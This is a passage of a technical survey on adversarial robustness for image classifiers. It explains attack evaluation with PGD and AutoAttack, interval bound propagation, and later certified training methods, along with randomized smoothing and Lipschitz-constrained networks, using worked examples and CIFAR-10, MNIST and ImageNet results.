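A shared test removes much of researchers' freedom to choose a favourable attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, for example, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a small module that rescales the internal activations of a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. CIFS, an older module in the same comparison, gained 2.2 points under PGD but lost 0.6 under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have made a slightly harmful change look like an improvement.

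Small differences at the top of a leaderboard are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The 0.31-point gap between MeanSparse and Wu and colleagues' transformer is 31 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. On a new test set of the same size, each score would typically shift by about 0.4 points by chance. Researchers have also tuned their methods against these same images for years.

A model that ranks high for robustness under one norm may not rank high under another. Huang and colleagues trained three residual networks against L∞ perturbations and tested them under both of the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. One of the networks is a modified version of the WRN-70-16 by Peng and colleagues.

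| Network | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 20 million generated images | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| Modified WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images | 71.07% | 68.71% |

The ranking under L2 is the reverse of the ranking under L∞. The differences under L2 are small, but a gain of nearly four points on the L∞ leaderboard brought no improvement against L2 perturbations. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings can also change with the budget.

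The leaderboard's fixed attack, AutoAttack, can also miss adversarial examples because it targets the nine wrong classes with the largest logits, which are not always the easiest to reach. For example, a class whose logit trails the correct one by 2 takes two steps to reach if each step closes the gap by 1, but a class that trails by 4 takes only one if a step of the same size closes the gap by 4. The attack in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead ranks the wrong classes by an estimate of this distance. In tests on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, it fooled every network on more images than AutoAttack did, so the leaderboard figures for those networks are somewhat too high.

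## Training with interval bounds that no attack can break

An attack can miss errors even on a network trained for provable robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained one for an L∞ budget of 0.1, and PGD missed a perturbation within that budget that makes the network classify a handwritten eight as a "two". An exhaustive search found it. Their plot of the loss around the image shows that the perturbation sits in a corner of the allowed set, while the gradient points elsewhere over much of the set. PGD also keeps bouncing between the edges of the set without reaching the corner unless its step size shrinks enough.

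Adversarial training lowers the loss on images found by an attack, which may be smaller than the true worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces the attack with a calculation that gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Matthew Mirman and colleagues trained networks with interval bounds in 2018. Gowal and colleagues made the approach much more effective later that year and published their work at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2019 as *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*.

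### Exact solvers and faster, looser bounds

A verifier is a program for proving that no allowed perturbation changes an image's label. It certifies the image if it can show that every wrong class's logit stays below the correct class's logit under all allowed perturbations.

Given enough time, a complete verifier can determine whether a network is robust on any image. Gowal and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, following Tjeng and colleagues. A ReLU unit passes positive inputs on unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, so it behaves linearly if the sign of its input is fixed. If the input can have either sign, the solver has to treat the two cases separately. Once it has chosen a case for every such unit, the whole network is linear and the largest lead is easy to find. But 20 undecided units allow about a million combinations, and the largest network that Gowal and colleagues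 tested this way has 230,000 hidden units. They gave the solver ten minutes per image, tried a simpler linear program if it didn't finish, and counted the image as not robust if both failed. Their certified accuracies may therefore be slightly too low.

Newer complete verifiers still run out of time on adversarially trained networks. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tested one of these verifiers on adversarially trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. For each network, the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image, although the MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 93.83% at a budget of 0.3.

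An incomplete verifier computes an upper bound on the largest lead. It is much faster, but it can fail on an image that is in fact robust. The main rival to IBP was a method of this type that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter introduced in 2018 and soon extended to larger networks with two co-authors. It relaxes each undecided ReLU unit. If the unit's input $h$ lies between a negative limit $l$ and a positive limit $u$, the method no longer requires the output to be exactly $\max(h, 0)$. It allows any output between two straight lines, of which the upper one is

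$$\frac{u\,(h - l)}{u - l}$$

This makes the set of possible outputs convex, and the bound on the lead becomes a linear function of the pixels that is easy to maximize. But methods of this kind compute such a bound for every unit in every layer, which can make training hundreds of times slower, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*.

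### Passing intervals through a network

IBP keeps only two numbers for each unit, a lower and an upper limit on its value. Each pixel value $x$ starts with the interval from $x - \varepsilon$ to $x + \varepsilon$. A fully connected or convolutional layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. If $\mu$ holds the midpoints of the incoming intervals and $r$ their half-widths, the outgoing ones are

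$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the new limits are the function's values at the old limits. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

An example network has two inputs, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, and two ReLU units whose outputs are the logits. The first unit receives $x_1 - x_2 = 0.3$ and the second receives $2x_1 + x_2 = 1.2$. The second unit corresponds to the correct class, so the wrong class's lead is $0.3 - 1.2 = -0.9$.

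With ε = 0.1, the half-widths are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for the first unit and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for the second. The first logit lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second between 0.9 and 1.5. The lead is therefore at most 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the point is certified. Here we can also compute the maximum lead exactly. Both units are always active, so the lead is $(x_1 - x_2) - (2x_1 + x_2) = -x_1 - 2x_2$. Its maximum is −0.6, reached at the lowest input values, $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.1$.

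With ε = 0.19, the first unit's input lies between −0.08 and 0.68, so its output lies between 0 and 0.68. The second logit lies between 0.63 and 1.77. The bound on the lead is now 0.68 − 0.63 = +0.05, so IBP fails to certify the point. A complete verifier would split the first unit into its two cases. If the unit is on, the lead is at most −0.33, which it reaches at the inputs 0.31 and 0.01. If it is off, $x_1$ cannot exceed $x_2$, and the lead is at most −0.93. The true worst case is therefore −0.33, so the point is robust.

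| Bound on the wrong class's lead | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| Convex relaxation | −0.60 | −0.29 |
| Exact | −0.60 | −0.33 |

The interval bound is too high because it treats the two logits as independent. At ε = 0.19, the first logit reaches 0.68 only if $x_1$ is 0.69, and the second falls to 0.63 only if $x_1$ is 0.31, so no single image can produce both. For budgets up to 0.2, the interval bound on the lead is −0.9 + 5ε and the exact value is −0.9 + 3ε, so IBP stops certifying this point at ε = 0.18.

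### The last layer and the training loss

Part of this error is easy to avoid. Most classifiers end with a linear layer that has no activation function after it, so one can subtract the logits before bounding them. Gowal and colleagues call this eliding the last layer. Suppose a hidden unit $u$ lies between 0 and 1, the wrong class's logit is $2u$, and the correct class's is $3u + 0.5$. Bounding the logits separately allows the wrong class to lead by up to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Subtracting first gives a lead of $-u - 0.5$, which is at most −0.5.

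For training, they combine the bounds into a set of worst-case logits $\hat z(\varepsilon)$, in which the correct class has its lower limit and every other class has its upper limit. In the example with ε = 0.1, these are 0.5 and 0.9. Their cross-entropy loss is 0.513, compared with 0.341 for the clean logits and 0.437 for the worst perturbation that actually exists. The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss:

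$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y)$$

With κ = 1/2, the example's loss is 0.427. The second term is at least as large as the highest loss an attack could reach, so the image is certified if that term is below log 2 (about 0.693). At ε = 0.19, the term is 0.718, slightly too high to certify the image.

### Why the budget has to rise slowly

Training begins as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues kept these values for the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps. Over the next 50,000 steps they raised ε steadily to its final value and lowered κ to either 1/2 or 0, keeping whichever gave the better result. The final ε was 10% above the test budget, because this helped the networks withstand perturbations of new images. For MNIST they trained with ε = 0.4 for tests at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

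Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) explained why IBP training needs such a slow start in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. In an untrained network, each layer multiplies the average width of the intervals by $\frac{n}{2}$ times the average size of a weight, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit. With a standard weight initialization, this factor is $\sqrt{n}/4$, or about 45 when $n = 32{,}768$. A few such layers make the bounds so wide that they give almost no information about the image.

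When Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with the full perturbation budget of 0.4 from the start, none exceeded 11.35% accuracy. That is exactly the share of ones among the test digits, so the networks presumably learned to label every image a one.

They also tested the elided last layer and the choice of loss separately. The alternative loss was softplus, which earlier work had applied individually to each wrong class's lead over the correct class. The table gives the median certified accuracy over ten training runs on MNIST, using interval bounds at a perturbation size of 0.4.

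| Loss | Last layer | Small network | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | Bounded separately | 69.91% | 79.76% | 81.68% |
| Softplus | Elided | 73.79% | 80.04% | 81.97% |
| Cross-entropy | Bounded separately | 74.33% | 81.90% | 83.61% |
| Cross-entropy | Elided | 75.06% | 81.98% | 83.67% |

Cross-entropy helped at every size, while elision mattered mainly for the small network. Network size mattered more than either, since moving from the small to the large network added 8.6 points with the full method.

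### Certified accuracy on four datasets

Gowal and colleagues raised certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 from an earlier 80.68% to 91.95%, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.78% to 32.04%. They report these results as verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. They also trained a network on ImageNet, with images reduced to 64×64 pixels and a budget of 1/255, and it reached 6.13% certified accuracy. That is very low, but a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 0.1%, and they knew of no earlier network with a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet.

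The table compares the IBP networks with ordinary training and with the best earlier certified accuracies they cite.

| Dataset and budget | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, IBP | Under PGD, IBP | Certified, IBP | Certified, earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.35% | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% | 80.68% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 99.35% | 98.34% | 89.66% | 85.12% | none |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 94.87% | 85.18% | 67.54% | 62.40% | 62.44% |
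| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.34% | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% | 53.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.34% | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% | 21.78% |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | 51.16% | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% | none |

The CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255 somewhat overstates IBP's improvement. The earlier figure of 21.78% comes from the convex-relaxation method, but Gowal and colleagues also list a network by Dvijotham and colleagues that reached 26.67% at a budget of 7.65/255. That budget is only slightly easier, so IBP's advance over earlier work was probably closer to six points than to ten.

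Much of IBP's advantage came from its speed. On one GPU, a pass through the MNIST training images with the small network took 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP, 8.5 seconds for seven-step PGD training and two minutes for the convex relaxation. Gowal and colleagues could not run the convex method on their large network. They still used a lot of computation, training their CIFAR-10 networks for 3,200 passes through the data on 32 of Google's specialized processors.

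### What the guarantee costs

IBP lowers clean accuracy by one point on MNIST and by 34 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the network misclassifies about half of all unaltered images. Adversarial training on the same set of architectures kept 79.67% clean accuracy.

In these experiments, IBP was more accurate than adversarial training under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, scoring 34.77% compared with 24.05%. Gowal and colleagues caution that this holds only for their relatively small networks. Under a weaker attack of 20 PGD steps without restarts, their large IBP network scored 39.9%, while Mądry and colleagues' published network scored 47.04%.

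Mao and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they tuned every method carefully on one seven-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they found:

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| EDAC, a later form of adversarial training | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

The IBP and PGD networks were almost equally accurate under attack. Robustness is uncertain on only 20 of the 10,000 test images for the IBP network, while the PGD network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere below 35.93%. In exchange for that certainty, the IBP network's clean accuracy is 30 points lower. The tradeoff is worse for anyone who can use a larger network, since adversarially trained networks now exceed 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget.

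### How loose bounds become tight

Interval bounds on an ordinary network are usually too wide to prove anything. But on the IBP-trained MNIST network at 0.3, they gave a verified error of 8.21%, compared with 8.05% from the exact solver. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%, a difference of 48 test images.

The bounds tighten because the training loss depends on them. If a network is robust but its intervals are wide, the loss computed from those intervals is high, and gradient descent changes the weights to make them narrower. In the two-unit example, the looseness comes from $x_1$, which raises both logits. Suppose training reduced the first unit's weight on $x_1$ from 1 to 0. At ε = 0.19, that unit's input would then lie between −0.39 and −0.01, so its output would always be zero. The interval bound on the lead would fall from +0.05 to −0.63, which would also be the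 exact worst case. The network would be easier to verify, but it would lose the use of one of its two units.

Shi and colleagues found that IBP training favours units that are off for every allowed perturbation, because such units have the tightest bounds. Gowal and colleagues observed that most weights in their first-layer filters were close to zero, and concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent. This probably explains much of the lost clean accuracy and why larger networks helped.

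Networks trained with IBP can be hard to verify with anything other than interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP and certified it at a perturbation radius of 0.3. Interval bounds certified 89.32% of the test images. CROWN, an improved linear relaxation, certified 34.74%, and Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation certified only 2.23%, even though both are normally tighter than intervals. One likely reason is that the lower line in a linear relaxation can fall below zero, so the relaxation allows a ReLU unit to have a negative output. Intervals never allow this, so training with them does nothing to keep this kind of error small.

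### The exception at 2/255

With the small CIFAR-10 budget of 2/255, the convex relaxation certified 53.89% of test images, compared with 50.02% for IBP. The convex method also did better on the small architecture, with a published result of 47.25% against 43.57% for IBP, and on the medium one, with 53.41% against 45.22%. IBP reached 50.02% only on the large network, which was too large for the convex method. But when Gowal and colleagues trained networks with the convex method themselves, they certified only 50.04%, two test images more than with IBP, and clean accuracy was six points lower.

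The convex method seems to give training slightly better feedback when the budget is small. Training also tightened the interval bounds least at this budget, where they certified 44.12% of images and the exact solver certified 50.02%. This may be because narrow input intervals add little to the loss even if the network widens them more than necessary, so training does less to tighten the bounds.

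### Whether others could reproduce the CIFAR-10 result

Zhang and colleagues retrained the large network with IBP and came close to the published results on MNIST. At ε = 0.3, interval bounds certified between 90.24% and 91.53% of test images, depending on the schedule for κ, compared with the published 91.79%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their best run certified 29.19% of test images, compared with the published 31.56% for interval bounds.

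They asked Gowal and colleagues about the difference and learned that the published network had needed an extra loss term, computed on PGD perturbations, that is not in the paper's two-part loss. Without this term, certified accuracy was 26.48% with interval bounds and 27.09% with the solver, about five points below the published 32.04%. Training time also mattered. Gowal and colleagues mention in their supplement that a run with smaller batches and 350 passes through the data, instead of 3,200, reached 28.30%.

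Other groups could not reproduce the published CIFAR-10 result by training a network from the paper's description. The guarantee for the original network still holds, because a proof about a network is valid however someone trained it. Google DeepMind's code repository, *Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, includes a trained network with 49.49% clean accuracy and 31.56% certified accuracy under interval bounds, exactly as published.

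Later groups exceeded the figure using interval bounds without the PGD term. Shi and colleagues chose initial weights that keep the average interval width constant from layer to layer, normalized the activations in every layer, and penalized wide intervals and dead units early in training. Training took only 160 passes through the data. Mao and colleagues kept these changes and tuned the settings more thoroughly.

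| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP training | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, with the PGD term | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| Gowal and colleagues, without it | not reported | 27.09% |
| Zhang and colleagues, best run | 41.57% | 29.19% |
| Shi and colleagues | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| Mao and colleagues | 48.51% | 35.28% |

Mao and colleagues' version of IBP also certifies 93.80% of MNIST images at 0.3 and 55.99% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. The CIFAR-10 result beats the convex relaxation's 53.89%, so the original exception was at least partly due to how well people could train with intervals at the time. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, likewise found that published settings were often poorly tuned. They report that the best certified training methods still rely on interval bounds, although newer ones combine them with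 attacks, which helps most when perturbations are small.

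## Later certificates from tighter training, added noise and limited sensitivity

Interval bounds certify about 35% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, while the best adversarially trained networks classify about 75% correctly under AutoAttack. Researchers have tried to raise certified accuracy in three ways. Some keep ordinary ReLU networks and the L∞ norm but change the training loss. Others classify by a vote over noisy copies of the image. Still others build networks that limit how much the output can change for a given change in the image. The last two methods work best against L2 perturbations.

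### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Zhang and colleagues combined fast interval bounds with tighter but slower linear relaxations in CROWN-IBP, presented in the same 2019 paper as their attempt to reproduce the IBP results. CROWN-IBP uses intervals to bound the hidden units and a linear relaxation to bound only the final output. During training, it can shift gradually from these combined bounds to plain interval bounds. It certified 53.97% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 33.38% at 8/255.

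Training with linear relaxations alone gives worse results than training with intervals, even though the relaxations give tighter bounds, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Jovanović and colleagues explained this in 2022 by showing that tighter relaxations can make the training loss discontinuous and harder to optimize.

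Such a jump can come from the rule CROWN commonly uses to pick the lower of a ReLU unit's two bounding lines. If the unit's input can rise further above zero than it can fall below, the lower line is "output equals input". Otherwise it is "output equals zero". For an input between −1 and 0.99, the rule picks "output equals zero", so the lower limit on the output is zero. If a small weight change raises the input's upper limit to 1.01, the rule switches lines and the output's lower limit drops to −1. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump because it describes only the line in use. With intervals, the output's lower limit is zero in both cases.

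Whether tighter bounds lower certified accuracy depends on the perturbation budget. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned CROWN-IBP and IBP, CROWN-IBP certified 60.94% of images at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP certified 34.41% and IBP 35.35%. In their automatic search, CROWN-IBP did well at 8/255 only if it had almost entirely switched to interval bounds by the end of training.

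### Training between the attack and the bound

Several newer methods aim between the loss of adversarial training, which is at most the true worst case, and that of IBP, which is at least the true worst case:

- **SABR** (Müller and colleagues, 2023) runs an attack, places a small box around the perturbation it finds, and passes intervals through the network for that box only. The box always stays inside the allowed set.
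- **TAPS** (Mao and colleagues, 2023) splits the network in two. It passes intervals through the first part and runs a PGD attack on the second, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of the intervals' overestimate. A variant called STAPS starts from a small box, as SABR does.
- **MTL-IBP** (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) computes both losses in full and takes the weighted average $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}$.

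The two-unit network used earlier to illustrate IBP shows the effect. At ε = 0.19, the wrong class's true largest lead was −0.33, but IBP's upper bound was +0.05. If SABR's box has a half-width of τ times ε and contains the worst point, the upper bound on the lead is −0.33 + 0.38τ.

| Training loss at ε = 0.19 | Wrong class's lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack | −0.33 | 0.542 |
| SABR, τ = 0.1 | −0.29 | 0.558 |
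| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | does not apply | 0.630 |
| SABR, τ = 0.7 | −0.06 | 0.662 |
| Intervals over the whole set | +0.05 | 0.718 |

The best setting varies greatly with the perturbation budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used an α for MTL-IBP of 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, and a τ for SABR of 0.01 and 0.7 at the same budgets. At the smaller budget, a small amount of interval loss is enough to keep the network's robustness provable, and training is otherwise close to ordinary adversarial training.

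These mixed losses are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that a network is robust. That has to be proved after training, with a complete verifier. Modern complete verifiers use fast linear bounds to rule out as many combinations of ReLU cases as possible. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, a fast incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of images and a slower complete one certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, a difference of less than one percentage point.

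### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Each of these methods first appeared with its own code, training schedule and tuning. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues put them all into one software library and searched up to 250 settings per benchmark for their seven-layer network. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
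| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS or STAPS, whichever certified more | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on IBP by more than eight points in certified accuracy and eleven in clean accuracy. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is almost six points higher, but it certifies only 13 more of the 10,000 test images.

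Kaulen and colleagues object that reporting a single pair of figures for a method hides its trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Two networks trained with the same method may differ by several points on both measures, depending on a setting such as α. They therefore searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. With SABR at 2/255, for example, they found one network with 80.15% clean and 64.44% certified accuracy, and another with 81.96% and 64.11%. Both networks have higher clean and certified accuracy than CTBench's SABR result.

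Their fronts for 8/255 lie close together, and all four methods in the main study contribute to the combined front. Plain IBP reached 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy. Much of MTL-IBP's advantage in clean accuracy had therefore come from better tuning. They conclude that progress at this budget has stalled since IBP training began.

They also criticize the common practice of choosing settings on the test images, though they followed it in their main experiments to stay comparable with earlier work. When they instead chose settings on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, every method's front was worse at 2/255. Holding out images may also have left fewer for training, which could explain part of the drop. Still, published certified accuracies are probably somewhat too high as estimates for new images, although the proofs for individual test images remain valid.

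### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two papers from 2026 use adversarially trained networks, which are more accurate than certified ones, as teachers. In both, the student has the same architecture as the teacher. Its training combines a term that makes it imitate the teacher with one that keeps its interval bounds tight.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares activations just before the last layer. It penalizes the distance between the teacher's activations on the clean image and a range of student activations that runs from those under attack toward the interval limits. Over six training runs at 2/255, CC-Dist raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy hardly changed.

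Melis and colleagues compare class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}$$

where δ is a perturbation found by attacking the student. The student has to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.7 and another class 0.3, the first term is lowest when the student's logits for them differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Ordinary adversarial training has no such stopping point, because its loss always falls further when the correct class's lead grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother.

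| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of these ReLU networks at both budgets, but it leads retuned MTL-IBP by only about half a percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, AD-CERT certified 28.19% of images using distillation, while Kaulen and colleagues certified 30.67% by retuning the older MTL-IBP, with almost the same clean accuracy.

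Tuning also affects the comparison between the two distillation methods. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist in their own setup at 2/255, with the teacher and settings they used for AD-CERT, it certified 59.80% of images instead of the published 64.60%. They acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist could narrow the gap.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing leaves the network's internals alone. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many such noisy copies with a base network, and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ under the noise, no L2 perturbation shorter than

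$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, the base network that would lose its majority soonest. This network separates the winning class from everything else by a flat boundary. If the boundary lies at distance $d$ from the image, a noisy copy lands on the winning side with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to $p$ gives $d = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. An attacker who moves the image straight toward the boundary by less than $d$ leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the winning side. Any other base network with the same $p$ also keeps its majority under any shift shorter than $d$.

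Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for instance, uses 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to select a class and another 10,000 to estimate its probability. The formula then uses a lower confidence limit on $p$, which has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the true value. If the limit is below 1/2, the classifier abstains.

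Suppose 90% of the copies vote for the winning class and σ is 0.5. With 100 copies, the lower limit is about 0.775 and the certified radius is 0.38. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 0.890 and the radius is 0.61, close to the 0.64 that unlimited copies would give. The sample size also caps the radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.9993 and the radius is 1.60. Ten times as many copies would raise this cap only to about 1.91.

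More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of votes but makes the images harder to recognize. To certify a radius of 0.5, the winning class needs 97.7% of the votes with σ = 0.25 and 84.1% with σ = 0.5. The base network must therefore be accurate on very noisy images, and most later progress came from improving this network.

Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Li and colleagues raised the figure to 56% by attacking the smoothed classifier during training, computing the gradient from averages over noisy copies. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% without training anything. A pretrained diffusion model removes the noise, and an ordinary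 pretrained classifier then labels the result. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together serve as the base network.

The main drawback is the amount of computation needed at test time. Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies takes 10,000 runs of the base network, and with a diffusion denoiser each run involves two large models. Even a prediction without a certificate requires a vote over noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes a faster method and tries it on two small computers, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4.

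An L2 certificate also covers some L∞ perturbations. On CIFAR-10, every L∞ perturbation of up to 2/255 has an L2 length below 0.44, so a certified L2 radius of 0.44 covers them all. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at 2/255 in this way, a higher share than for any of the ReLU networks above, though their guarantee is probabilistic. At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74, which is much harder to reach.

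### Networks that cannot change quickly

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $Ld$. For a classifier whose logits have a known constant $L$ under the L2 norm, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius as

$$R = \frac{m}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

where $m$ is the margin between the largest logit and the second largest. The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the cheapest way to close the margin, which is to lower the top logit by $m/2$ and raise its rival by $m/2$. This moves the vector of logits by $m/\sqrt{2}$, and the input has to move at least $1/L$ times as far. If $L = 1$, a margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.141, or 36/255, the smallest radius on which papers usually compare these networks. One run of the network gives both the label and the certificate.

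It is hard to find a valid $L$ that is small enough. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$ for the whole network, but it is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

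Designers avoid this waste by making the weight matrices orthogonal, so that they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Each layer's constant is then exactly 1, and so is the product. Some methods add a penalty that makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. Others compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, or change the optimizer so that each step produces another orthogonal matrix. The training loss must also reward large margins. Brau and colleagues warn that otherwise a network with a constant of 1 can produce certificates that are correct but close to zero.

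Transformers suit this approach poorly because ordinary attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Their output depends on products of the input with itself, so there is no limit to how fast it can change. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) built on a transformer variant that replaces attention with shifts, which move some feature channels horizontally or vertically so that neighbouring positions exchange information. With generated training images, the network reached 73.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. An earlier certified transformer had reached 33.1%. But a residual network with the same number of parameters, also trained with generated images, had already reached 87.0% clean and 78.1% certified accuracy.

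The strongest results come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's *LipNeXt* (2026). Their network also uses shifts, which they prove are essentially the only filters that can act on one channel at a time and preserve all distances. Between shifts, it applies orthogonal matrices. The optimizer keeps these matrices nearly orthogonal and corrects the small errors after every pass through the data. This takes little enough computation to train networks with billions of parameters. BRONet, in the table below, is a convolutional network from 2025.

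| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | L2 36/255 | L2 72/255 | L2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The middle rows use the same architecture, so they show the effect of generated images fairly directly. The gain is 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest. Without those images, enlarging the network raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting.

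On ImageNet, their network with two billion parameters certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4% at that radius, with 41.0% clean accuracy. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had used smoothing to certify 54% at radius 1, more than twice the share, though the smoothing method benefits from large pretrained models and its guarantee is probabilistic.

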